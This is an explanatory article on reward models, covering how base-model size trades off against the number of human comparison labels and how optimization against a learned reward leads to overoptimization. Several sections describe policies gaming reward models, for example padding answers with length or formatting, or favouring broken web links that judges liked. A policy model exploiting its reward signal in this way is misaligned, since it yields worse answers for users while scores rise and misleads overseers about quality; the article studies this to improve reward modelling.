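# How pretrained model size affects the labels a reward model needs and its resistance to overoptimization

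## Reward models, comparison labels and overoptimization

A reward model is a neural network, built from a pretrained language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how highly people would rate the answer. Developers use this number to choose among answers or to train the system that writes them. They rely on predictions because human judgement is slow and expensive, and a training run produces far more answers than a panel of experts could read.

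*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described this situation as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The true reward is available for only a small fraction of episodes, or complete attempts at a task, but the system is evaluated on all of them. Learning from these labelled episodes alone is generally very slow. One remedy in the paper is to train a predictor on them and use its estimates in place of the missing rewards. With language models, an episode is usually one prompt and one answer, and the predictor is the reward model.

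Labels vary greatly in price. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gathered about 65,000 human judgements on summaries of Reddit posts, and the training set took labellers thousands of hours. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reported costs of about £0.41 for an example labelled three times by crowdworkers and at most about $0.0025 per example for a self-hosted language model. Expert labelling remained expensive and hard to scale because few experts are available. Crowdworkers or a model can supply cheap labels for work they are able to judge, but when only experts can judge it, it matters how well a reward model can learn from a few labels and whether starting from a larger pretrained model helps.

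### From comparisons to scores

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one on a scale, so the usual label is a comparison in which one judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt.

A reward model is fine-tuned from a pretrained language model, called the base model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector of numbers for each. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, that vector has 4,096 numbers, according to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). The model's output layer turns the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a scalar head, a single row of weights that turns the last token's vector into one score. This method has barely changed since 2020. *High-Value Training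 Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also replaces the output layer with a linear head, and reads the score from a dedicated marker token.

The reward model's head adds a few thousand randomly initialized weights to the billions from pretraining, and fine-tuning then typically adjusts all of them. This large share of pretrained weights motivates the hope that larger base models need fewer labels. If pretraining has already produced features that track, say, factual accuracy or relevance, the comparison labels are only needed to determine how much each feature counts.

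The standard loss for one comparison, in the form that Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, use, is

loss = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good)),

where r_good is the score of the answer the judge preferred, r_bad is the score of the other, and the logarithm is natural. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the judge actually made.

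Suppose a judge preferred A to B, and the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.313. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.313. In both cases, training raises A's score and lowers B's. The gradient on the scores is proportional to the probability the model gives to B being preferred, so it is almost three times as large when the scores are swapped.

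A reward model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, which is chance performance. Large score differences in the wrong direction push the loss higher. On human labels the loss seldom gets near zero, because judges disagree. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of a sample of comparisons. If judges split three to one on every pair, no reward model could average a loss below 0.562. Loss curves for human data therefore tend to move in a narrow band, and a drop of a few hundredths can be a real improvement.

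The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, and a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging reward models by their calibration, downstream effects and held-out accuracy, which is the share of unseen comparisons from the same source that the model predicts correctly.

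### Selecting and training against the score

The policy is the model that writes the answers. The simplest way to improve its answers with a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change, but the selected answers follow a different distribution from the ones it would normally produce.

KL divergence measures how different. Take the answers that the optimized policy gives, compute for each the logarithm of its probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the initial one, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Zero means no change. For best-of-n the usual formula is

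KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Typical factor by which selection raises the probability of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 370 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 22,000 |

The last row, at 60,000 draws, is about as far as anyone has pushed the method in this literature. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went that far in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to check a prediction they had made from the first thousand draws. Taking sixty times as many draws added only four nats of KL divergence.

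The formula gives an upper bound on the divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) disproved the common claim that it is exact in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, using a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.693 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the n draws rarely repeat, as is normal for answers of a paragraph or more, but it can be far too high for yes-or-no questions.

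Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards whatever scored well, over many rounds. To keep the policy from wandering, developers usually subtract a penalty:

R = r − β log(π/π₀),

where r is the reward model's score, π and π₀ are the answer's probabilities under the current and the initial policy, and β sets the strength. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 150 times likelier than it was at the start loses about 0.5 from its score. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in training.

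KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods, and only comparisons within a method are safe. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so ten nats represents a different amount of optimization in each.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Overoptimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define it similarly, as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

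An invented example shows the mechanism. The labelled answers run from 50 to 200 words, and judges prefer the longer ones because they are more complete. The reward model learns to give one point per hundred words. True quality also rises by one point per hundred words, but only up to 250 words. Beyond that, each extra hundred words is padding and lowers quality by a point. The initial policy's answers average 120 words, for a score of 1.2 and a quality of 1.2. Mild optimization lengthens the answers to 200 words, and both figures rise to 2.0. Strong optimization lengthens them to 400 words, which raises the score to 4.0 but lowers quality to 1.0, below the initial policy's 1.2. Held-out accuracy would not reveal this decline, because the held-out answers also run from 50 to 200 words, and the reward model is always right in that range.

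Length is the usual example of a reward model bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred answers in preference datasets, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) ranks the exploitation of writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. But reward models can also favour concise answers. In tests on school mathematics in *One Bias After Another* (2026), a reward model built on the older DeBERTa network picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series showed the opposite bias, picking the correct solution 71.0% of the time when it was wordy and 84.9% when it was concise.

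A reward model's score can also rise faster than true quality while quality still improves. If the score equals true quality plus independent random error, picking the highest-scoring answer partly selects for errors that raise the score. When quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, a formula in Gao and colleagues implies that half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. Such error alone doesn't explain a fall in quality, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to relations that hold among the labelled answers but break down outside them, as in the length example above.

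Overoptimization also occurs outside toy cases. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization policies against one reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with human preferences. Measuring this effect with human judges takes many labels, so most later measurements come from experiments that use a large reward model instead.

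### Two claims about size and three measures of efficiency

Researchers use "size" to mean the number of parameters. One claim is that a reward model fine-tuned from a larger base model needs fewer comparison labels. The other is that a larger reward model withstands more optimization before true quality starts to fall.

Two reward models can be equally accurate on labelled comparisons but differ in how well they resist overoptimization. In the length example, a second reward model that learned to score completeness itself would have the same accuracy on the labelled range after training on the same labels, but only the model that learned length would fail under strong optimization. Gao and colleagues conjectured that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever mix of size and data had produced that loss, though they called their evidence weak.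 If they are right, the claim about robustness would largely reduce to the claim about labels.

"Sample efficiency" means how few comparisons a reward model needs to reach a given level of performance, but how large a difference in efficiency looks depends on whether it is measured in labels or in accuracy. Suppose a small model reaches 65% held-out accuracy with 8,000 comparisons and 68% with 32,000, while a large one reaches 68% with 8,000. The large model is four times as efficient in labels needed to reach 68%, and three points more accurate when both have 8,000 labels. Where the accuracy curves are nearly flat, a small gap in accuracy corresponds to a very large ratio of labels. If the small model instead plateaued at 67%, the ratio would be infinite because it would never reach 68%.

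The remaining measure is the true quality that a policy reaches after optimization, again at a fixed number of labels. This measure matters in practice and takes the most resources to obtain. The reward model's accuracy alone does not determine it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers that policy is likely to write. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

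### Held-out, shifted and harder episodes

Whether a reward model can score episodes beyond the labelled ones depends on which episodes they are. Ordinary test accuracy measures how well it scores held-out episodes, which come from the same source as the labelled ones.

Shifted episodes are those that optimization has moved away from the labelled distribution. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimization to this shift, because the reward model learns from the initial policy's answers and then scores a policy that drifts further from them with every update. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which even a crude change, replacing some words in the answers with random ones, lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 65.69%. But a shift does not always make the reward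 unreliable. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained for 100 steps on a reward from a language-model judge, and the average reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout. True accuracy could be measured because the tasks had an answer key.

Harder episodes are too difficult for the judges who supplied the labels. On these episodes, more labels from the same judges may only train the reward model to reproduce their mistakes more precisely, and testing it requires a more reliable source of truth than the judges. The same 2025 survey reports that reward models trained on easier tasks can still improve policies on harder ones. This is encouraging, but training on easy tasks with reliable labels is a more favorable starting point than training on hard tasks with unreliable ones.

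### What else changes with size

Studies of size nearly always compare members of one model family, and larger members have usually had more pretraining compute as well as more parameters. A benefit that such a study attributes to parameters may therefore come from longer or better pretraining. Compute grows roughly with parameters multiplied by training tokens. Askell and colleagues trained all their models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on the same 400 billion tokens, so the largest had about 4,000 times the compute of the smallest. The Qwen3 family, which supplies the reward models in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues, follows the same pattern, with every size trained on over 30 trillion tokens according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). In Google's Gemma 3 family, larger models are also trained on more data. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 2 trillion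 tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model and 14 trillion for the 27-billion one, so the larger model had 27 times the parameters but nearly 190 times the compute.

The effect of size is even less clear across model families. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 40 models on the same preference data and found that replacing the usual Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved benchmark results by 3% to 14%. Training between pretraining and reward modelling also matters. With Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters, they scored 72.9 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, when they started from the plain pretrained model, and 84.2 when they started from a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on example answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor to that test, likewise found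 that every post-trained version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama was a better starting point than the plain one. An eleven-point difference at the same parameter count is a reason to be careful with curves that plot performance against size alone.

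## Accuracy on held-out human comparisons

The most direct test of whether larger base models need fewer labels is to train reward models of several sizes on varying numbers of comparisons and measure their held-out accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues did this with their summaries of Reddit posts, training seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on all the comparisons, approached the accuracy of a single human judge.

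Each reward model started from a language model already fine-tuned on more than 100,000 human-written summaries. The two slopes therefore describe how quickly a model that can write summaries learns to judge them. A model without that training might need more labels.

### An exchange rate between size and labels

If the effects of size and labels simply add up, then in percentage points

accuracy = c + 1.8 log₂(parameters) + 1.1 log₂(comparisons),

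where c is a constant. A model twice as large gains 1.8 points. To gain as much from labels alone, a developer has to double the comparisons 1.8/1.1 = 1.6 times, which means collecting about 3.1 times as many. For someone who already has 64,000 comparisons, doubling the size of the reward model would be worth about 135,000 more.

This rate assumes that doubling the labels adds the same 1.1 points at every model size. It also assumes that "size" stands for everything that grows with it, including pretraining compute. The rate is sensitive to small errors in the two slopes. If one slope were 0.2 points too high and the other 0.2 points too low, doubling the size could be equivalent to multiplying the labels by as little as 2.3 or as much as 4.7.

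The range of the data is a tighter limit on the exchange rate between model size and labels. The data cover only 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Those three doublings add 3.3 points, the same gain as making the model 3.6 times as large. For bigger differences in size, the exchange rate depends on extrapolating the label curve beyond the measured range. Going from the smallest model in the study to the largest should add about 11 points. To match that gain, the smallest model would need 1,300 times as many labels, or over ten million comparisons if it started from 8,000.

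Disagreement among labellers also limits how accurate a reward model can be. Two labellers in the study agreed on 72% of the training comparisons. A reward model can score higher than that, depending on how the disagreement is distributed, because it can always predict the more popular answer while a second labeller sometimes picks the less popular one. If every pair divides opinion equally, 72% agreement means that about 83% of labellers prefer the more popular answer, so a perfect reward model would score 83%. If labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect model would score 72%. The true ceiling lies between these figures. A model at 72% that gained 1.8 points per doubling would reach about 83% after six doublings, at 64 times its original size. At the ceiling, neither more labels nor more parameters would improve accuracy, so a larger model could no longer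 make up for having fewer labels.

### A lower rate for dialogue

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked whether money is better spent on a larger dataset or a larger model. Their crowdworkers held conversations with a language model and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. Separately, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the last. They trained each model for one pass through the data at a fixed learning rate, so its accuracy partway through training also estimated what it would reach with fewer labels.

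Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of both size and label count. The trend was most regular for the helpfulness comparisons alone, to which they fitted

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, which the paper uses elsewhere, a doubling of size adds about 0.5 points and a doubling of labels about 1.0. The exchange rate itself is the same whatever the base of the logarithm.

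| | Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Bai and colleagues, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained per doubling of size | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Points gained per doubling of labels | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Increase in labels that matches a doubling of size | 3.1 times | 1.4 times |
| Increase in labels that matches a tenfold increase in size | 43 times | 2.9 times |

The two studies found nearly the same gain in accuracy from more labels, but their estimates of the gain from a larger model differ by a factor of nearly four. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, against 77% between researchers and labellers in a sample from the summarization study. These noisier labels can't easily explain the difference, because noise in the test labels should flatten both slopes, and only the one for size is flatter. Bai and colleagues also gave all their models a stage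 of preference pretraining, which the summarization models did not have.

Part of the difference seems to come from the data. When Bai and colleagues trained their own reward models on the summarization comparisons, the regular trend disappeared. Behaviour changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and they concluded that it was difficult to make simple predictions from size for this dataset. They suggested that the break might be related to the 6-billion-parameter model that had generated the summaries. The sizes in the original study, 160 million to 13 billion parameters, span this break. Its 1.8 points per doubling may therefore average over one large jump and so overstate the benefit of a doubling at either end.

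The value of extra labels also varies between datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) trained reward models on growing portions of four preference datasets, with 30,000 to 200,000 examples each, and found that the effect on held-out accuracy depended on the dataset. On RewardBench, which covers tasks that may lie outside the training data, more examples did not help for most datasets on most tasks, and sometimes they lowered the score. If extra labels from a source add nothing, no number of them can match the gain from a larger model, but this reflects the limits of those labels and isn't evidence for large models.

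Larger models also lose less accuracy when their training labels conflict, a benefit the fitted slope doesn't capture. Developers often train on such labels, and the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons are an example. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the smallest model and by only 1.5% for the largest. A developer with conflicting labels may therefore gain more from a larger model than half a point per doubling.

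### Whether the gain comes from comparisons

Larger language models predict text better, and perhaps that alone makes them better at judging answers. If so, it would be enough to fine-tune a model on good answers and pick whichever new answer it assigns the higher probability. Askell and colleagues compared this approach, called imitation learning, with ordinary reward modelling across their whole range of model sizes. They trained the reward models on both answers in each pair and the imitation models on only the preferred one. At test time, the imitation models chose the answer with the higher average log-probability per token.

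The reward models were far more accurate on the summarization comparisons, which were split into 64,000 pairs for training and 29,000 for testing. They also did better on two other tasks in which answers can be better or worse by degrees, choosing the most sensible continuation of a story and judging which of two scenarios is more pleasant. Their lead on these ranked tasks tended to grow with model size. On tasks with only right and wrong answers, such as whether a Python function passes its tests, the two methods performed about equally well and improved with size at about the same rate.

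Askell and colleagues suggested an explanation: when quality comes in degrees, an imitation model must either train on only the few best examples or learn to copy mediocre ones, whereas a reward model can learn from every pair. They added that their imitation models were unusually strong on code because those models had already trained on a lot of Python.

Similarly, in the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, making the summary-writing model larger did not reliably bring its probabilities closer to the labellers' choices. On pairs of summaries from policies already trained on human feedback, those probabilities agreed with the labellers no more than half the time, while the reward models agreed 62% of the time. For graded qualities, a larger base model seems to help mostly when combined with human comparisons, which supports the idea that pretraining supplies the features and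 the labels determine how to weight them.

### When the curves converge

In a more recent experiment, larger reward models did better overall, but small and large models converged as the training set grew. The exchange rate assumes that the gap between them stays constant. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) built reward models for individual users by expressing each person's preferences as a weighted sum of a few shared scoring functions. They varied the number of training examples and the size of the Qwen 2.5 model that computed those functions.

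The data came from PRISM, a collection of preferences from about 1,500 people around the world. The method requires people who have judged the same answers, and few of these people had, so the researchers had language models play the users and generate 50 preferences per prompt. A simulated user may follow simpler rules than a person, and a small model could learn simple rules completely if it saw enough examples. The researchers also used a different performance measure, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The result is more useful as a reason to be cautious about assuming parallel curves than as an estimate for human labels.

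A larger model can keep saving the same share of labels even as the accuracies of large and small models converge. Suppose a small model is 8 points short of the ceiling with 10,000 comparisons and a large one is 4 points short, and every fourfold increase in labels halves both shortfalls. The shortfalls are then 4 and 2 points with 40,000 comparisons, and 2 and 1 with 160,000. The gap between the models shrinks from 4 points to 2 and then to 1, but the small model always needs four times as many labels to match the large one. Catching up does become less valuable, since a developer with plenty of labels gives up very little accuracy by choosing the small model.

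### Small models with better data

By 2025, small reward models were beating much larger ones on public benchmarks. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources, and kept 26 million after curation. They trained eight reward models with at most 8 billion parameters. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The larger model still scored higher on RewardBench and its successor.

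This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size at a fixed number of labels, because the two models had different training data. The comparison within the series is more useful because those models were trained on the same 26 million pairs. Reward models built on Qwen3 averaged 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 at 1.7 billion, 77.8 at 4 billion and 79.3 at 8 billion. Size therefore still helped with about 400 times as many pairs as in the summarization study, but the gain per doubling fell from about 2.9 points between the two smallest models to 1.5 between the two largest. The choice of model family mattered more. An 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8, which is 6.5 points above the Qwen3 model of the same size, while going from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters within Qwen3 added 4.1 points.

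Curation greatly affected how much additional labels helped. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the initial seed data. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to overtake the 70-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues also varied how carefully people checked the labels. Checks by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the benchmark average by 0.4 points. Notes on what to look for in each case brought the gain to 1.1 points, and search engines and other tools brought it to 3.2. This last gain is larger than the 2.6-point gap between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

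By contrast, filtering did not help Stiennon and colleagues. Their reward models got worse when they removed the comparisons labellers felt less confident about, and did not improve when they left out the labellers who agreed least with the others. The difference is probably that they had trained and monitored their own labellers, so even an uncertain label carried some information, whereas the Skywork team started from over 40 public sources of very uneven quality, many with labels written by language models. Estimating how many additional labels match a given increase in model size only makes sense if those labels are as good as the existing ones.

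The Skywork results add limited evidence to the older slopes for two reasons. Language models produced most of the labels, guided by examples that people had checked. The benchmarks also use tasks from other sources, so a one-point difference in their average is not equivalent to a one-point difference in held-out accuracy.

### Saving labels without a larger model

Using a larger base model is one way to get more out of each label. Another is to choose the comparisons more carefully. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind kept the reward model and the policy at about 9 billion parameters and changed how they collected labels. In the standard procedure, the initial policy writes all the answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains only afterward. Their procedure updates both models after every 64 comparisons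 and tries to choose the most informative comparison to label next.

It finds that question by estimating its own uncertainty. The reward model has a hundred small extra networks attached, which give slightly different scores. For each prompt, the policy writes sixteen answers, and the judge sees the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the networks. One prompt asked for the sentiment of a remark about drinking water. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a judge's choice between them would give the model almost no new information. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

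With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the standard procedure with 200,000. Based on the slopes from the summarization study, a tenfold saving in labels is equivalent to making the reward model four times as large, while the slopes for helpfulness put the figure at about 140 times. Few developers could afford a reward model 140 times as large, so if helpfulness is the better guide, choosing good questions is far cheaper than adding parameters.

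The tenfold figure should be discounted somewhat. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the human judges and also decided which policy had won. Asghari and colleagues measured the policy's win rate, which rose partly because they trained on fresh answers from an improving policy, a benefit distinct from having a more accurate reward model. They also projected a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this deserves much less weight than the measured result because it extends the curve for the standard procedure from about 200,000 labels to a billion.

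Another approach extracts more information from each pair. An ordinary comparison records which answer won but not by how much. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used agreement among annotators as a sign of how strong a preference was, and trained the reward model to put a wider gap between the two answers' scores when agreement was higher. On MultiPref, which has four annotations per pair, this raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over the standard loss. It matched the standard result with about 30% fewer pairs.

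With a 30% saving, the standard loss needs about 1.4 times as many pairs. Doubling the model's size would save as much at the helpfulness slopes, and making it about a quarter larger would do so at the summarization slopes. But the method needs several annotations for every pair, so it saves human effort only if the developer was going to collect them anyway. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected only one label per pair so they could cover more pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried signals of preference strength that take less effort to collect. The time annotators took to respond gave no useful signal, and the annotators' own statements of how strongly they felt brought a gain of 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

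### Pairs unlike the training pairs

The studies of size include a few checks on how well accuracy carries over to other kinds of answers.

In the most encouraging test, Stiennon and colleagues took reward models trained only on Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with the labellers 62.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 66.5%, close to the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with one another. That is a gain of about 1.7 points per doubling of size, nearly the same as on Reddit. With only two models, the match could be a coincidence, but nothing here suggests that size helps only on text from the training source.

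Accuracy suffers more from a change in answer quality. Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They explained that good answers are harder to tell apart, that the training data contain few of them, and that two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. Human judges have similar difficulty. In the summarization study, agreement was as high as 85% when the best labellers compared a model's summary with a human-written one, and about 65% when the weakest compared two summaries from the same trained policy. Because optimization produces pairs of good, similar answers, average held-out accuracy overstates how well a reward model can rank the answers of an improved policy.

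Held-out accuracy also counts the judges' mistakes as correct answers. A reward model learns from many judges, so it can average out their individual mistakes. On about 320 test comparisons, Bai and colleagues' largest model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. But a reward model cannot average out a mistake that most judges share. The researchers told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. A reward model that learns to favour such links becomes more accurate on held-out comparisons.

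## Reward models given extra preference training before the human labels

Public websites hold millions of judgements that developers didn't have to pay for, such as readers' votes on answers and editors' reversals of bad changes. Askell and colleagues used judgements like these for preference pretraining, an extra training stage between language pretraining and fine-tuning on the target comparisons. Bai and colleagues' reward models also went through this stage, so the slopes they fitted for model size and number of labels include its effect.

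The model first learns to predict text, then trains on millions of comparisons drawn from websites, and finally trains on the few thousand or tens of thousands of comparisons that reflect what the developer wants. For the middle stage, Askell and colleagues took 5.8 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more votes as better, adding a bonus if the asker had accepted it. They also used 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comment threads that differed only in the last comment, and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism.

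They then fine-tuned on seven tasks that had little in common with these sources, including the summarization comparisons and several sets of moral judgements. With 500 comparisons per task, preference pretraining clearly raised average accuracy for models above roughly a billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the large models still gained, but less. The threshold is approximate because they tested no sizes between 810 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Large reward models may therefore need fewer labels partly because of a training stage that does not appear to help small ones.

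Askell and colleagues found that preference pretraining helped consistently only when they added a second loss, which trained the model to predict the text of the better item in each pair. With the comparison loss alone, preference pretraining helped when there were very few target labels, but with more of them it did worse than skipping the stage. Extra text prediction alone made almost no difference. They suspected that a model trained only on comparisons learns trivial features, such as length or the frequency of certain tokens, that transfer poorly to other tasks.

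### Why good-or-bad labels transferred better than rankings

Askell and colleagues found that binary data prepared reward models better than ranked data, even though a reward model's scores put answers in order. They converted each pair in which A beat B into two judgements: A tagged "good" should outscore A tagged "bad", and B tagged "bad" should outscore B tagged "good". With 500 comparisons, accuracy on the target tasks was about 5 points higher after binary pretraining than after ranked pretraining, and the gap was 2 points with 5,000.

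Their explanation is that a ranking learned from forum votes can conflict with the ranking the target task requires, in which case fine-tuning has to undo the first ranking before it can teach the second. Fine-tuning has less to undo if the model has learned only a rough division into good and bad.

One experiment used 676 made-up symbols in a random order. Some models first learned versions of the order scrambled by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, and then trained on the true order. The more scrambled the first order, the more comparisons a model needed to learn the true one, and beyond a certain amount of scrambling it did worse than a model with no preference pretraining. A model given binary pretraining, which taught it only which symbols belonged to the top half, did about as well as one that had learned a moderately scrambled order. Binary pretraining is therefore less useful than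 pretraining on a ranking very close to the target, but much safer when nobody knows how close the ranking is.

### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how this extra preference training scales. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, using each pair once. They chose StackExchange after a trial with 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.4 on RewardBench after training on StackExchange, 77.0 after Reddit and 69.0 after Quora. Training only on StackExchange's mathematics pairs gave 83.3, so the benefit did not depend on covering many subjects.

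Before any fine-tuning, they measured the loss on twelve test sets as the number of forum pairs grew. How the loss changed depended on what made one answer better than another in the test set.

| Kind of test | The better answer is | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | the one without a deliberate flaw | loss falls | loss falls | loss falls |
| Objective | the correct one | no improvement on any test | falls slightly on two tests, rises on some harder ones | falls on all six tests |
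| Subjective | the one that people or GPT-4 preferred | no downward trend | no downward trend | no downward trend |

The smallest model saw the same 15 million pairs as the largest, but learned nothing from them that carried over to the objective tests, which cover mathematics, code, factual knowledge and following instructions. Askell and colleagues' threshold shows a similar pattern. In both studies, only a large model could use the extra comparisons, so they did not make up for a small model's size.

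### The style explanation

Wang and colleagues attributed the flat subjective results largely to style, measured by an answer's length and its number of lists, headings and bold passages. Forum voters somewhat favour longer answers, and early in training the models relied on length more heavily than the voters did. On held-out forum pairs, accuracy was 82% almost from the beginning when voters had chosen the longer answer, but it started at 57% and rose slowly during training when they had chosen the shorter one. Larger models and longer training both weakened the link between length and score.

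However, crowdworkers and GPT-4 often choose long, heavily formatted answers. A reward model that no longer scores such answers higher loses accuracy on tests built from those judges' choices, even if it has become better at judging content.

To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues added a weighted sum of the style differences to the difference in scores, and fitted the weights to the labels of each test. This adjusts every model's scores to the judges' taste in style, so the remaining differences between models mostly reflect how well they score content. With this control, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the subjective tests, except where GPT-4 had supplied the labels, and there it remained slightly worse. The control made little difference on HelpSteer2, which was labelled by trained annotators with detailed guidelines. Style can thus explain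 why size seemed not to help on subjective tests, but not why more forum pairs still did not lower the loss, which Wang and colleagues left as an open question.

Best-of-n selection gave similar results. Each reward model picked the best of 256 answers from the same 7-billion-parameter policy, and another language model judged the chosen answers. The larger reward model picked shorter answers. It did clearly better on Arena Hard, where the judge's instructions call for concise answers. AlpacaEval's instructions don't call for concision, and its raw results followed length so closely that the two sizes were hard to tell apart until the researchers corrected for length.

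### Ten times the size against a hundred times the labels

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned their 7- and 72-billion-parameter models, with and without the forum stage, on three preference datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 comparisons), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and RLHFlow (about 800,000). They reported accuracy with style control.

The large model trained on 7,000 comparisons and the small one trained on 800,000 can be compared without the forum stage. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the large model picked the correct answer 70.20% of the time and the small one 67.97%. The small model did much better on competition mathematics, with 78.98% against 69.94%. Across all 18 reward-model tests in the study, the large model scored higher on eight, lower on nine and the same on one.

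The comparisons come from different sources, so they don't give a clean exchange rate between parameters and labels. Taken at face value, they would make ten times the parameters worth about a hundred times the labels, which is higher than the earlier rates of 43 times for summaries and 2.9 times for helpfulness. RLHFlow may contain more examples that teach a model to judge mathematics. The split between the two tests is also plausible because a larger base model has absorbed more facts in pretraining, while judging a long calculation may require practice on examples.

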